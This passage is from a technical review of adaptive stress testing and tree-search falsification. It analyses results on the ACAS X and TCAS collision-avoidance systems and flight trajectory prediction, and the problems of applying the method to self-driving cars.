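Seeds prevent the search from refining a good disturbance, but a different tree design avoids this problem. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) split the work between two searches in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their task is falsification, so they don't use likelihood.

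One test uses a model of a car's automatic transmission, with the throttle and brake as inputs. The method divides 30 seconds into five periods and holds both inputs constant in each. It also divides the throttle's range into three parts and the brake's into five, which gives 15 regions. A branch of the tree specifies a region for each period, such as "high throttle, no brake", but no exact values. A hill-climbing program then looks for the best values inside those regions by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. It runs for 5 to 15 seconds each time the tree gains a node. Its best result becomes the new node's score, and each node above takes the best score among its children, whereas MCTS-SA would take an average.

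The method visits only 20 to 40 of the full tree's 813,616 nodes. Zhang and colleagues compared it with hill climbing alone on several rules. To violate one rule, the car must reach a speed of 100 and then have slowed to 65 or less in the final second. To violate another, the engine speed must fall suddenly from above 4,770 to below 600 revolutions per minute. The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded with each of three hill-climbing programs.

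| Hill-climbing program | Speed rule, alone | Speed rule, with tree search | Engine rule, alone | Engine rule, with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Nelder–Mead | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Hill climbing has trouble with the speed rule because accelerating and braking change the score in opposite directions, and the search gets stuck on one of them. The tree can try "accelerate first, brake last" as a separate branch, but this takes longer. With CMA-ES, a successful search for a violation of the speed rule took 787 seconds on average with the tree and 209 without it. On one rule about a fuel controller, random sampling succeeded in all ten trials and beat every version of the tree-search method.

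The researchers also tried progressive widening, with *k* = 0.7 and the same α of 0.85 as in the aircraft tests. It made little difference on most rules but helped on the engine rule, where all 30 searches succeeded.

The number of periods mattered more. For the speed rule, none of 30 searches succeeded with three periods, 19 did with five, and 14 did with ten. Three periods were too few to represent the violation, while ten made the tree larger but the number of runs stayed the same. The tree in the aircraft tests has 50 levels, one for each second, so the shortage of runs relative to the tree's size is much worse there.

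A tester cannot simply add hill climbing to MCTS-SA. The two-layered method requires a simulator that accepts input values directly, and nearby seeds do not have similar effects the way nearby input values in a region do. The method also assumes that the system has no randomness of its own. Zhang and colleagues expect that using seeds to extend it to random systems would not be hard, but the search would then again include values whose neighbors do not have similar effects, which the regions are meant to avoid.

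### Systems that give a result only at the end

MCTS-SA runs the system under test at every time step. Some software cannot be run this way because it receives all its inputs at once and gets no feedback as it runs. Moss (2021) calls such systems open-loop in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*. His example is the trajectory predictor in an aircraft's flight management system, which turns a complete flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a predictor then under development for commercial aircraft.

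The adversary builds the flight plan one waypoint at a time, and each seed sets the direction and distance to the next waypoint and the wind there. The algorithm runs the predictor once, at the end of the rollout, and passes the result back up the tree, because the researchers judged that running it on every partial plan would take too much computation. Each plan has 12 waypoints, so a step-by-step search could need 12 calls per run instead of one.

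In another change to the rollout, the algorithm inserts the best seed it has found so far, instead of a random one, halfway through. This works better here than it would at a pedestrian crossing, because the distribution of waypoints and winds is the same at every step. A seed that produces a troublesome pair of waypoints in one plan will produce the same distances and directions in another if the neighbouring seeds match, and a very short leg stays short wherever it appears.

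A plan fails when the predictor's length for a turn differs by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius. The miss distance *d* is 100 × ln(10 / error), where the error is this difference in feet, so *d* is positive for a safe plan and negative for a failure. The adversary's reward is log *p* − *d* for a safe plan and 100 × (log *p* − *d*) for a failure.

This multiplication can penalize mild failures. If log *p* is −200, a safe plan with an error of 9 feet receives a reward of about −211, while a failing plan with an error of 11 feet receives about −19,000. The multiplier increases the reward only when log *p* − *d* is positive, which in this example requires an error of more than 74 feet. The reward can therefore steer the search away from small failures and toward severe ones, and the researchers caution that it may not suit other problems.

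The experiments used plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with *k* = 10, α = 0.3 and *c* = 10, and gave each method 5,000 runs. The baselines were random sampling, existing routes from a navigation database, and the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that repeatedly shifts its distribution towards the best samples.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure | Lowest miss distance |
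|---|---|---|---|
| Database routes | 0 | None | 411 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 | −1,128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | −1,077 |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −1,148 |

Tree search found failures in 88% of its runs and random sampling in 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the search returns to disturbances that have worked, but weaker evidence that it finds a wider range of failures. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and the researchers say that some differ only slightly. The worst failure tree search found was barely worse than the one random sampling found. Inserting the best seed into later runs probably also raised the count, since it repeats an input that has already caused trouble.

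The search found some failures that the other methods missed. In one, two waypoints were only about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end. This kind of case is more informative than one with duplicate waypoints, which a developer could easily rule out.

The study also reports that tree search found likelier failures than random sampling, with a relative likelihood of 13.1. This number is hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the mean log-likelihood of one method's failures by that of the other's. If both means are negative, a ratio above 1 means the first method's failures were less likely. The figure for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, looks more like a ratio of likelihoods than of logs. If both figures are ratios of likelihoods, the claim holds, but the failure count is the more dependable result.

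## What the search found in aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, the software that made the seed method necessary, was intended to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in operation since 1993. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, give the pilot a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The advisories concern only climbing and descending. Lee and colleagues tested several prototypes as part of the ACAS X validation team. RTCA, the American body that sets aviation standards, accepted the system in September 2018.

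In 2015, Lee and colleagues reported results from 1.5 million simulated encounters. The probability of an NMAC with the system, divided by the probability without it, was 0.0028 for ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS. ACAS X therefore prevented about 997 of every 1,000 NMACs, and the researchers wanted to know how the other three occurred.

### The simulated encounter

The simulator advances one second at a time, for at most 50 seconds. Each aircraft has sensors, a pilot and its own copy of the compiled ACAS X program.

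For two aircraft, the simulator draws the initial positions, speeds and headings from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM), a statistical model fitted to radar data from across US airspace. The sampling procedure favours realistic initial states that are likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The initial state then stays fixed for the whole search.

LLCEM also describes how pilots fly when they have no advisory. Every second it gives each pilot a random change of airspeed, a vertical speed and a rate of turn. These commands are the only disturbances in the tests. The sensors have no noise, and the pilots always obey advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. During the first delay they keep flying as they had intended. The advisory then sets their vertical speed, but their turns and airspeed remain random.

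A delay of a few seconds matters in such an encounter. Suppose a pilot is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, when ACAS X issues an advisory to climb at the same rate. She loses 125 feet in the five seconds before she reacts. She then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the response ACAS X is designed for, and loses another 39 feet before the descent stops. The total, 164 feet, is more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that rules out an NMAC.

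This set-up excludes some causes of failure. Lee and colleagues note that safety evaluations of ACAS X include sensor noise and altimeter errors, but in their own tests the adversary could cause an NMAC only through the way the pilots flew.

### Two aircraft

The researchers ran the search from 100 initial states with two aircraft, and 18 of the searches returned a path with a near mid-air collision (NMAC). For the other 82, they could not tell whether the search had missed an NMAC or none was possible.

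In one of the 18, the aircraft turn towards each other at between 2,000 and 2,800 feet. Aircraft 1 is slightly higher, and ACAS X advises pilot 1 to climb, which is sensible at that moment. But both pilots keep to their own plans during the delay, and the aircraft cross in altitude. When pilot 1 begins to climb, his aircraft is below the other and moves towards it. ACAS X then reverses its advice, directing aircraft 1 to descend and aircraft 2 to climb. The pilots need three more seconds to react and then more time to change direction, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

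The timing of the crossing was one of several causes. The turns shortened the time available, and aircraft 1 had changed its vertical speed twice before the first advisory. Lee and colleagues found such combinations in most of the NMACs and seldom saw one with a single cause.

Some of the other NMACs depend on how the simulator models pilots. In several, the pilot accelerates hard in the wrong direction during the five-second delay before obeying the advisory. Pilots do not normally fly like this, and ACAS X resolved most such encounters. In others, two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly climbs or dives towards the other just before they pass. In real cockpits, ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before the first advisory, so they are less likely to make such a move. The simulator doesn't model the effect of these warnings, so the researchers conclude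 that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts.

An engineer could make ACAS X step in earlier to guard against a sudden dive, but pilots would then get more advisories in encounters that would have ended safely. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often pilots really dive like that. The search can't be used to estimate that frequency because it takes the pilots' behaviour from the model.

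### Three aircraft

In the three-aircraft test, the simulator spaces the aircraft evenly around a circle, heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The search found an NMAC from 25 of 100 initial states, with 1,000 runs per search instead of 2,000. The 25% rate is not comparable with the 18% for two aircraft, because the two tests drew their initial states from different models.

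The most informative NMACs came from a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. When two aircraft are in conflict, their systems exchange messages to settle which climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, each pair settles this separately. Suppose A is to pass above B, and B above C. If A is also to pass above C, only B receives conflicting messages, one to climb and one to descend. B stays level, while A passes above it and C passes below.

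The third pair may instead settle on C passing above A. Each aircraft is then told to pass above one neighbour and below the other, and none is clearly in the middle. Three pairs with two choices each allow eight combinations, two of which are circular in this way. Circular combinations are rarer in practice than two in eight because the choices depend on the aircraft's positions and are not random.

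In the published example, ACAS X first instructs one aircraft to descend and two to climb. All three then receive conflicting messages, and ACAS X switches to a special advisory for multiple threats. Lee and colleagues report that this typically leaves all three aircraft with instructions to follow the same climb rate. The pilots obey, the aircraft continue to converge without gaining vertical separation, and an NMAC occurs after 38 seconds.

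When the researchers showed this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both already working on the problem. The result gave the developers an example of a known fault, but it is more valuable as evidence about the search, because the algorithm found a real design fault without any information about coordination.

In another encounter, one aircraft is caught between a second below it and a third descending from above. Lee and colleagues doubt that any advice could have resolved it satisfactorily. This encounter has a probability density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the coordination failure. These densities are more comparable than most because both encounters have three aircraft, start from the same model, and differ in length by only one second. The gap suggests that the coordination failure deserved attention first.

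### Failures that only one system has

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS also needs to know where ACAS X does worse. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extended AST to look for encounters that end in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A tester could also run ordinary AST on ACAS X and replay each NMAC with TCAS, but the search wouldn't use TCAS's results, so it could spend most of its time on encounters that end in an NMAC with both systems.

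The differential version runs two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gives both the same seed at every step. The tree search is the same as before, but the reward now has five terms:

- The adversary earns the bonus *R*_E if the ACAS X simulation ends in an NMAC.
- If that simulation ends safely, the adversary loses its miss distance, *d*₁.
- The adversary loses *R*_E if the TCAS simulation ends in an NMAC.
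- If that simulation ends safely, the adversary earns its miss distance, *d*₂.
- At every other step, the adversary receives the sum of the two log-probabilities.

The next table shows how the first four terms work, with invented distances and a bonus of 1,000.

| ACAS X simulation | TCAS simulation | Sum of the first four terms |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | Miss by 800 feet | 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 |
| NMAC | NMAC | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
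| Miss by 600 feet | Miss by 900 feet | −600 + 900 = 300 |
| Miss by 600 feet | Miss by 3,000 feet | −600 + 3,000 = 2,400 |
| Miss by 800 feet | NMAC | −800 − 1,000 = −1,800 |

The tester wants the outcome in the first row, but the fourth row scores higher even though neither system failed. The adversary can earn as much by pushing the TCAS aircraft further apart as by bringing the ACAS X aircraft closer together. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 1,600 to rank the real failure first. Lee and colleagues don't report the bonus they used. This problem is limited because the two simulations are identical until the systems give different advice, which leaves little time for the miss distances to differ greatly.

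A shared seed gives the pilots the same commands as long as both simulations are in the same state. Once the advice differs, the states differ too, and the same seed may make a pilot turn in one simulation and fly straight in the other. If an NMAC then occurs in only one of them, the difference in flying may be partly responsible, along with the difference in advice.

The 2018 experiment also used a term, absent from the journal article, that heavily penalised paths in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory. Lee and colleagues added it because the ACAS X team already knew about such cases and wanted to see others. The failure count therefore largely excludes such cases.

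Each search had 3,000 runs, took three hours on one processor, and returned its ten best paths. The 2,700 searches would therefore have taken one processor 8,100 hours, or about 11 months. For the journal article, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| System under test | Baseline | Initial states searched | Initial states with an NMAC | Failing paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
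| ACAS X | TCAS | 2,700 | 10 | 28 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 | 39 |

The researchers emphasise that TCAS had 39% more failing paths than ACAS X. The number of initial states is a better measure, because up to ten paths come from the same search and may be near copies. By that measure, TCAS failed alone about twice as often as ACAS X, in 22 initial states (0.81%) compared with 10 (0.37%). If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The experiment alone is moderate evidence in favour of ACAS X, but much larger studies with random sampling also support it.

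In one encounter where only ACAS X fails, each aircraft is climbing or descending toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off, but the aircraft lose over 700 feet of vertical separation in the five seconds before the pilots react, and they cross in altitude before they can level off. ACAS X then issues stronger advisories in the same directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. With TCAS, neither pilot receives an advisory, and the aircraft pass without an NMAC.

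ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories. On one set of 293,101 encounters, it alerted 52% less often. Late alerts are a disadvantage when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In another encounter where only ACAS X failed, one aircraft was turning while it climbed at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the NMAC by advising both pilots earlier.

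TCAS could also alert too late. In one encounter that ended in an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS gave its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer again. TCAS then reversed its advice, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded. When the pilots followed the new advice, the aircraft crossed a third time and the NMAC occurred. ACAS X advised the pilots slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to ACAS X's better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed, since the system receives that aircraft's altitude only in steps of 25 feet.

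### Comparison with random sampling

To measure what tree search contributes, the researchers compared it with direct Monte Carlo sampling on 100 initial states with two aircraft. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop, rather than the same number of runs, because tree search needs extra computation between runs. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as the time limit rose to about 42 minutes, and direct sampling found none at any limit.

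This is a clear win for tree search at the task that AST sets, which is to find a failure from a given initial state. It is weaker evidence that random sampling is a poor way to find NMACs in general. Lee and colleagues also include a table of results from studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in which ACAS X has an NMAC rate of 1.744 in 10,000 on about six million LLCEM encounters. The search from 100 initial states, with 2,000 runs each, used 200,000 runs and found NMACs from 18 of them. At the rate in the table, 200,000 fresh random encounters would yield

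200,000 × 0.0001744 ≈ 35 NMACs.

So random sampling might have found about twice as many. The two figures are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

- The rate in the table is for version 0.10.3 of the ACAS X software, while the search tested version 0.8.5.
- The researchers don't say which sensor and pilot models lie behind the table. If these included noise, some of the 35 NMACs could not occur in the simulator that the search used.
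- Analysts sometimes fill a test set with dangerous encounters and then correct the rate with weights. If they did so here, the number of NMACs that a tester would actually see could be quite different from 35.
- Every random encounter in the table has a new initial state, while the search returned to the same 100.

The choice of encounters also has a large effect on the NMAC rate. On another set in the same table, ACAS X has a rate of 1.873 in 100, so 200,000 encounters would yield about 3,750 NMACs.

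The number of runs is also uncertain. In 2015, Lee and colleagues reported the same settings, the same 18% and 25%, and the same example encounters as in the journal version, so both publications appear to describe the same experiments, but the procedures differ. In the journal version, a single search of 2,000 runs covers the whole encounter. In the 2015 version, the algorithm runs a search, commits to the best seed for the current second, and can then search again for the next one. With 2,000 runs for each of 50 decisions, one encounter would take 100,000 runs, and 100 encounters would take ten million. At the rate in the table, ten million fresh encounters would yield about 1,700 NMACs.

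A comment in *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.mcts*, part of a later Python program called AST Toolbox, supports the larger count. It gives the number of simulator calls as about the number of iterations times the square of the path length. For 2,000 iterations and 50 steps, that is five million calls, compared with 100,000 for a single search. ACAS X was tested with a different program, so the comment can't confirm the count for those tests. If the aircraft tests did use the 2015 procedure, the tree could also guide the later seconds of an encounter, which a single search of 2,000 runs would leave mostly to random rollouts.

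Fixing the initial state may explain much of the difference between finding no NMACs and finding 35. Suppose that one initial state in 5,000 almost always leads to an NMAC and the rest almost never do. Random sampling that drew a new initial state for each run would then find about one NMAC in 5,000 runs. But a set of 100 fixed initial states has only a 2% chance of including a dangerous one. If it includes none, random sampling from those states will probably find no NMACs, however many runs are made.

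Real encounters are unlikely to divide so sharply, but the example shows that how well a method does can depend on whether it is allowed to change the initial state. Lee and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would give random sampling a new initial state for every run and the same total computing time as tree search. A tester could also combine the two methods by sampling many initial states, with a few runs from each, and then using tree search on the states whose runs came closest to an NMAC.

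The fixed initial state also affects what "most likely" means, because the reward includes the probability of the pilots' commands but not that of the initial state. In one of the encounters that only ACAS X failed, the aircraft start out heading away from each other while turning towards each other. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how the aircraft could have reached those positions. The search may have found the most likely NMAC from that initial state, but that state may hardly ever occur.

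## Why the original version was built for aircraft and not for cars

Lee and colleagues developed the original version of AST to help validate ACAS X, so it targeted aircraft. Its mathematics isn't specific to flight, but its behaviour models, failure event and search settings all came from aircraft collision avoidance, the only problem the researchers tested it on.

### The task behind the method

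Before a collision avoidance system can be certified, its developers need to understand the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) it still allows. Formal verification was difficult for a system of this size, and random sampling was too slow. An earlier study of TCAS had varied a few parameters of head-on encounters. In 2015, Lee and colleagues also pointed out that this approach left out most other encounters and made it hard to judge how likely each NMAC was.

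Most of the parts that AST requires also already existed for ACAS X. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the program, and Lincoln Laboratory had a statistical model of how pilots fly. An international standard gave the pilots' reaction times, and aviation had a definition of an NMAC. A team starting with cars would have had to choose many of these parts itself.

AST was arguably always a general method that was first used in aviation. In 2015, Lee and colleagues hoped to apply it to "a broad range of domains". The abstract of their journal article names autonomous cars alongside aircraft, and the article lists pedestrians and other vehicles among the possible disturbances. By 2018, Koren and colleagues had applied the method to a pedestrian crossing, using the same three simulator controls.

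The claim of generality was arguably also broader than the evidence supported. Every experiment in the 2015 paper and the journal article concerns aircraft, and the strongest evidence from driving comes from a different search algorithm. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST with deep reinforcement learning to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their test, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. The search produced a collision in 87.7% of 1,000 training runs, while random sampling produced none in 2,000 runs.

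This result supports the first conclusion only for the reward and the series of decisions, since both worked on a mature driving system. It is not evidence that the original tree search would have worked. The test was also narrow, because the adversary could only shift the truck's estimate of one vehicle's position.

### The assumptions compared

The table lists the main differences between the ACAS X tests and driving, and the change that each one calls for.

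| Assumption | ACAS X tests | Driving | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two or three aircraft, all with the same system | Many road users who react to one another | Control each road user separately |
| Behaviour | A national model learned from radar data | Habits that vary from place to place | Fit the disturbance model to local traffic |
| Time | One step a second, at most 50 steps | Commonly 10 to 20 steps a second | Search long paths efficiently |
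| Failure event | An NMAC, defined by two distances | A collision that the car may not have caused | Reward avoidable collisions |
| Sensing | Measurements without noise | Cameras, lidar and radar that make errors | Model how perception fails |
| Simulator | Light and exactly repeatable | Slow, and may not replay exactly | Use fewer runs and check that failures recur |

Besides the number of participants, the two settings differ in how much the system under test influences them. In the ACAS X tests, every aircraft carries the system and every pilot obeys it, so it influences everyone involved. Once a pilot responds to an advisory, the adversary no longer sets that aircraft's vertical speed, so it loses some of its control just as the encounter becomes dangerous. Driving software controls only its own car, and a pedestrian can still stop, turn or run until the moment of impact.

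Road users also respond to each other constantly. If one driver brakes, the driver behind has to brake as well, so a disturbance to one vehicle changes what the next one is likely to do. The simulated pilots, by contrast, follow their own plans until they receive an advisory.

### How many values the adversary sets

A pilot's command consists of a change of airspeed, a vertical speed and a rate of turn. For two aircraft over 50 steps, the adversary sets up to

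3 commands × 2 pilots × 50 steps = 300 values.

If both pilots follow advisories for the last 30 seconds, 60 of the vertical speeds drop out and 240 values remain.

In the pedestrian crossing scenario, each pedestrian has six values per step. Koren and colleagues tried paths of 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only the 100-step paths were long enough to cover the scenario. A path of that length has 600 values for one pedestrian and 1,200 for two.

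Suppose the car under test meets ten other vehicles at a busy junction over 20 seconds, and each vehicle has six values per step, as a pedestrian does.

| Test | Values per step | Steps | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| One pedestrian | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Two pedestrians | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Ten vehicles, 10 steps a second | 60 | 200 | 12,000 |
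| Ten vehicles, 20 steps a second | 60 | 400 | 24,000 |

The junction has 40 to 80 times as many values as the encounter between two aircraft. A tester can reduce that number by disturbing fewer things. Warner and colleagues, for example, used only two values per step, the errors in the nearest vehicle's position along and across the road. Their adversary could not change how any vehicle drove.

In tree search with seeds, the number of seeds understates the size of the problem, because the adversary picks one seed per step however many values that seed sets. At ten steps a second, the junction takes 200 seeds, only four times as many as the aircraft encounter. But each seed sets the behaviour of all ten vehicles at once. If a failure needs several drivers to make a 1-in-10 move in the same step, each additional driver makes suitable seeds ten times rarer.

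Having many values also makes the average returns less reliable. Suppose, for example, that every value follows a normal distribution and that a value *z* standard deviations from the mean lowers the return by *z*²/2. The total reduction from *n* random values then has a mean of *n*/2 and a standard deviation of √(*n*/2), which is about 12 for the 300 values of the aircraft encounter and 77 for the 12,000 values of the junction.

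A rare move, three standard deviations from the mean, lowers the return by only 4.5. The search needs about seven runs through the same seed to reduce the random error of an average to 4.5 in the aircraft encounter, and about 300 at the junction. The published settings give each seed at the root about six runs. At the junction, the tester can still compare two finished paths exactly, but the averages that guide the search towards likely failures are much noisier than in the aircraft encounter.

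### Why driving needs shorter steps

A one-second time step is short enough for simulating an encounter between aircraft. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 250 knots, approach each other at about 840 feet per second. On a direct collision course, they are within 500 feet of each other for about 1.2 seconds, so a simulator that checks once a second will check at least once during that time. A simulated car moving at 11.2 metres per second travels more than twice its own length in a second, and could pass through a pedestrian between two checks.

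Shorter time steps weaken the search because the tree grows one step at a time. With 2,000 runs and evenly spread visits, most branches end after three or four steps. For aircraft, those steps cover three or four seconds of flight, long enough for a turn that leads to a conflict. For driving simulated at ten steps a second, they cover less than half a second, in which a pedestrian walks about half a metre. The rollout then draws the rest of the pedestrian's movements at random.

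### Models of pilots and of traffic

The encounter model for two aircraft, LLCEM, comes from radar data, so the probabilities in the reward reflected how pilots actually flew.

Even for aircraft, not every test had this advantage. The three-aircraft tests drew their initial airspeeds, altitudes and vertical speeds from uniform distributions over chosen ranges, not from recorded encounters.

The most likely failure can differ between cities because traffic habits differ. Suppose one collision requires a pedestrian to cross against the signal and another requires a driver to run a red light. If the pedestrian's behaviour has a probability of 1 in 20 and the driver's has a probability of 1 in 200, AST should report the first collision. In a city where the pedestrian's probability is only 1 in 2,000 and the driver's is unchanged, AST should report the second, even though the car and its software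 are the same.

The first driving study didn't have a model of this kind. Koren and colleagues chose a normal distribution for the pedestrian's acceleration and set its spread by hand. They noted that real behaviour could depend on where the pedestrian and the car are and whether the pedestrian is paying attention, but left a more realistic model to future work.

The problem remained common in 2025. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare and dangerous driving situations and found limitations in the scenarios or data in 78 of them (71%), including geographic bias and test environments without city traffic or bad weather. Some studies also had simulated road users that behaved unrealistically. These figures count reported limitations and do not measure how far the models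 are from real traffic, but they suggest that driving researchers seldom have an equivalent of LLCEM.

### Sensing

ACAS X receives only four measurements of its own aircraft and three of each of the others (distance, bearing and altitude). The simulator supplied these measurements without noise.

This was a simplification for aircraft too. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues point out that real collision avoidance systems receive noisy inputs and that pilots vary in how they respond, and that existing validation methods only partly reflect this. Lee and colleagues planned to consider random sensor errors later. Adding them would not have changed the search algorithm, because a seed can set a sensor error in the same way it sets a pilot's turn.

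Perception in a car is harder to model because the software must first find objects in images and laser measurements. It may misjudge a pedestrian's position or miss her completely, and adding a small error to her position cannot represent a complete miss. The model must also describe how long an error lasts. In their 2021 review, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that loses sight of the vehicle ahead for one frame because of glare. The tracking software will very likely fill that gap, but a longer one is more dangerous.

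Warner and colleagues used a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance instead of measuring real sensor noise, which they describe as expensive to characterise and specific to the hardware. They treated this distribution as the worst noise a safety requirement would allow. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

This argument covers the size of the errors but not their persistence. A badly calibrated sensor could misplace a vehicle by one standard deviation in the same direction at every step. Each error would be within the normal range, but independent random errors would average one standard deviation in that direction over 50 steps only about once in a trillion runs. A sensor with small but constant errors could therefore be more dangerous than random sampling from the model suggests. AST can in principle model persistent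 errors if the state includes the previous error, but someone has to measure how long real errors last.

### Collisions and blame

An NMAC is easy to define and detect, and preventing it is the purpose of ACAS X. A developer therefore wants to know about almost any NMAC, whichever pilot's manoeuvre led to it. One exception was an encounter in which one aircraft was trapped between two others, which Lee and colleagues called "somewhat unfair as a test case" in 2015.

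Such cases are much more common on the road, where a car can be hit while it is standing still. A tester must decide how much bad behaviour by others the software should handle. Zhang and colleagues propose that a car should tolerate a certain level of it as part of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. A crash after tolerable misbehaviour then counts as a weakness of the car. They know of no method that defines this domain completely, so the boundary may remain vague.

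Warner and colleagues also tested a second search method on the commercial truck. This method trains a generative model to produce varied failures, and it found nine collisions in 300 runs. The researchers classed four as unavoidable, because avoiding them would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could, and the other five as failures of the planning software. The original reward would have given all nine the same bonus.

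### Simulator speed and exact replay

The ACAS X searches could run on a laptop. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs of the truck took more than 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each.

At that speed, one machine would take about 109 days to repeat the two-aircraft experiment, with 2,000 runs from each of 100 initial states, but searches from different initial states can run in parallel. At the $1.20 per hour that Warner and colleagues give for a cloud machine, all 200,000 runs would cost about $3,150, not counting software licences. A company could manage the expense of slow simulation at this scale. If the aircraft tests really used 50 times as many runs, as the 2015 procedure suggests, repeating them would cost about $157,000.

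Exact replay may be a more serious obstacle. Tree search with seeds assumes that the same seeds lead to the same state. Driving software often consists of several programs that exchange messages while they run, and a message that arrives slightly late can change what the car does. If this alters one step in 100, only 37% of 100-step paths will replay exactly. The tree would then combine returns from different situations at the same node, and a stored failure might not happen again when an engineer replays it.

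Shimanuki and colleagues list this among the problems of current simulators and cite several studies in which Apollo, an open driving platform, gave varying outcomes. Of the 110 studies, 51 (46%) had simulation issues, a category that also includes heavy computing demands and differences between simulated and real conditions. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between simulation and reality, so it is still unknown whether the failures they found would occur on a real truck.

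## The first driving test: a car and a pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues (2018) avoided most of these difficulties by simulating one simple car at a crossing with no other traffic. They kept the scenario simple to compare two search algorithms, the Monte Carlo tree search from the aircraft tests and deep reinforcement learning (DRL). They concluded that DRL finds more probable collisions with far fewer simulator calls, but their figures only partly support this.

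### The car and the three set-ups

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a car follows the vehicle ahead in its lane. When nothing is ahead, the car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second). Koren and colleagues changed the formula so that the car treats the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow. A pedestrian crossing the road has almost no speed along it, so the car normally stops at the crossing.

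The car ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it unsafe, because a person can walk quickly off the kerb into its path. They wanted to test whether AST could provoke bad driving, not to build a safe car.

They tested three set-ups, in which every pedestrian starts out walking towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second.

| Set-up | Pedestrians | Starting distance from the centre of the car's lane |
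|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 2 metres |
| 2 | One | 4 metres |
| 3 | Two, on opposite sides | 2 metres and 5 metres |

The starting distance largely determines how hard a collision is to find. The study doesn't give the car's starting position, but AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators.example_av_simulator package*, which documents a later version of the simulator, puts it 35 metres from the crossing. That version counts a collision when the pedestrian is within 2.5 metres of the car lengthwise and 1.4 metres sideways. If the car did not brake, it could hit someone on the crossing between about 2.9 and 3.4 seconds after the start. At 2.9 seconds, the pedestrian in set-up 2 is almost exactly in the middle of the lane, so she only has to keep walking to be hit. The pedestrian in set-up 1 is already 2 metres past the middle, so she would have to slow down or turn towards the car.

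### Disturbances and the tracker

Four of the six values that the adversary sets for each pedestrian are errors in the car's measurements. The measurements go through a tracker, a filter that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate. The tracker gives the difference between the measured and predicted positions a weight of 0.85. If a measurement puts the pedestrian 1 metre ahead of her predicted position, the tracker moves its estimate forward by 85 centimetres, so most of a sudden position error reaches the driving software.

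The disturbance model is a normal distribution with mean zero for all six values. Koren and colleagues list spreads of 0.01 and 0.1 for the two accelerations and 0.1 for the sensor errors. They use the usual symbol for a standard deviation but describe these as entries of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward* also treats them as variances, and assigns 0.1 to acceleration along the road and 0.01 to acceleration across it. The standard deviations of these accelerations are then about 0.32 and 0.1 metres per second squared.

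These spreads are very small. A pedestrian who stops within one second decelerates at 1.4 metres per second squared, or 14 standard deviations. Real people often do this at kerbs, but under this model it practically never happens. The "most likely collision" is therefore the most likely one for a pedestrian who hardly ever changes her pace.

### The reward

The adversary earns 0 for a collision. If time runs out without one, it earns −10,000, minus another 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. At every other step, the reward is

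−log(1 + *M*)

where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean. For one pedestrian,

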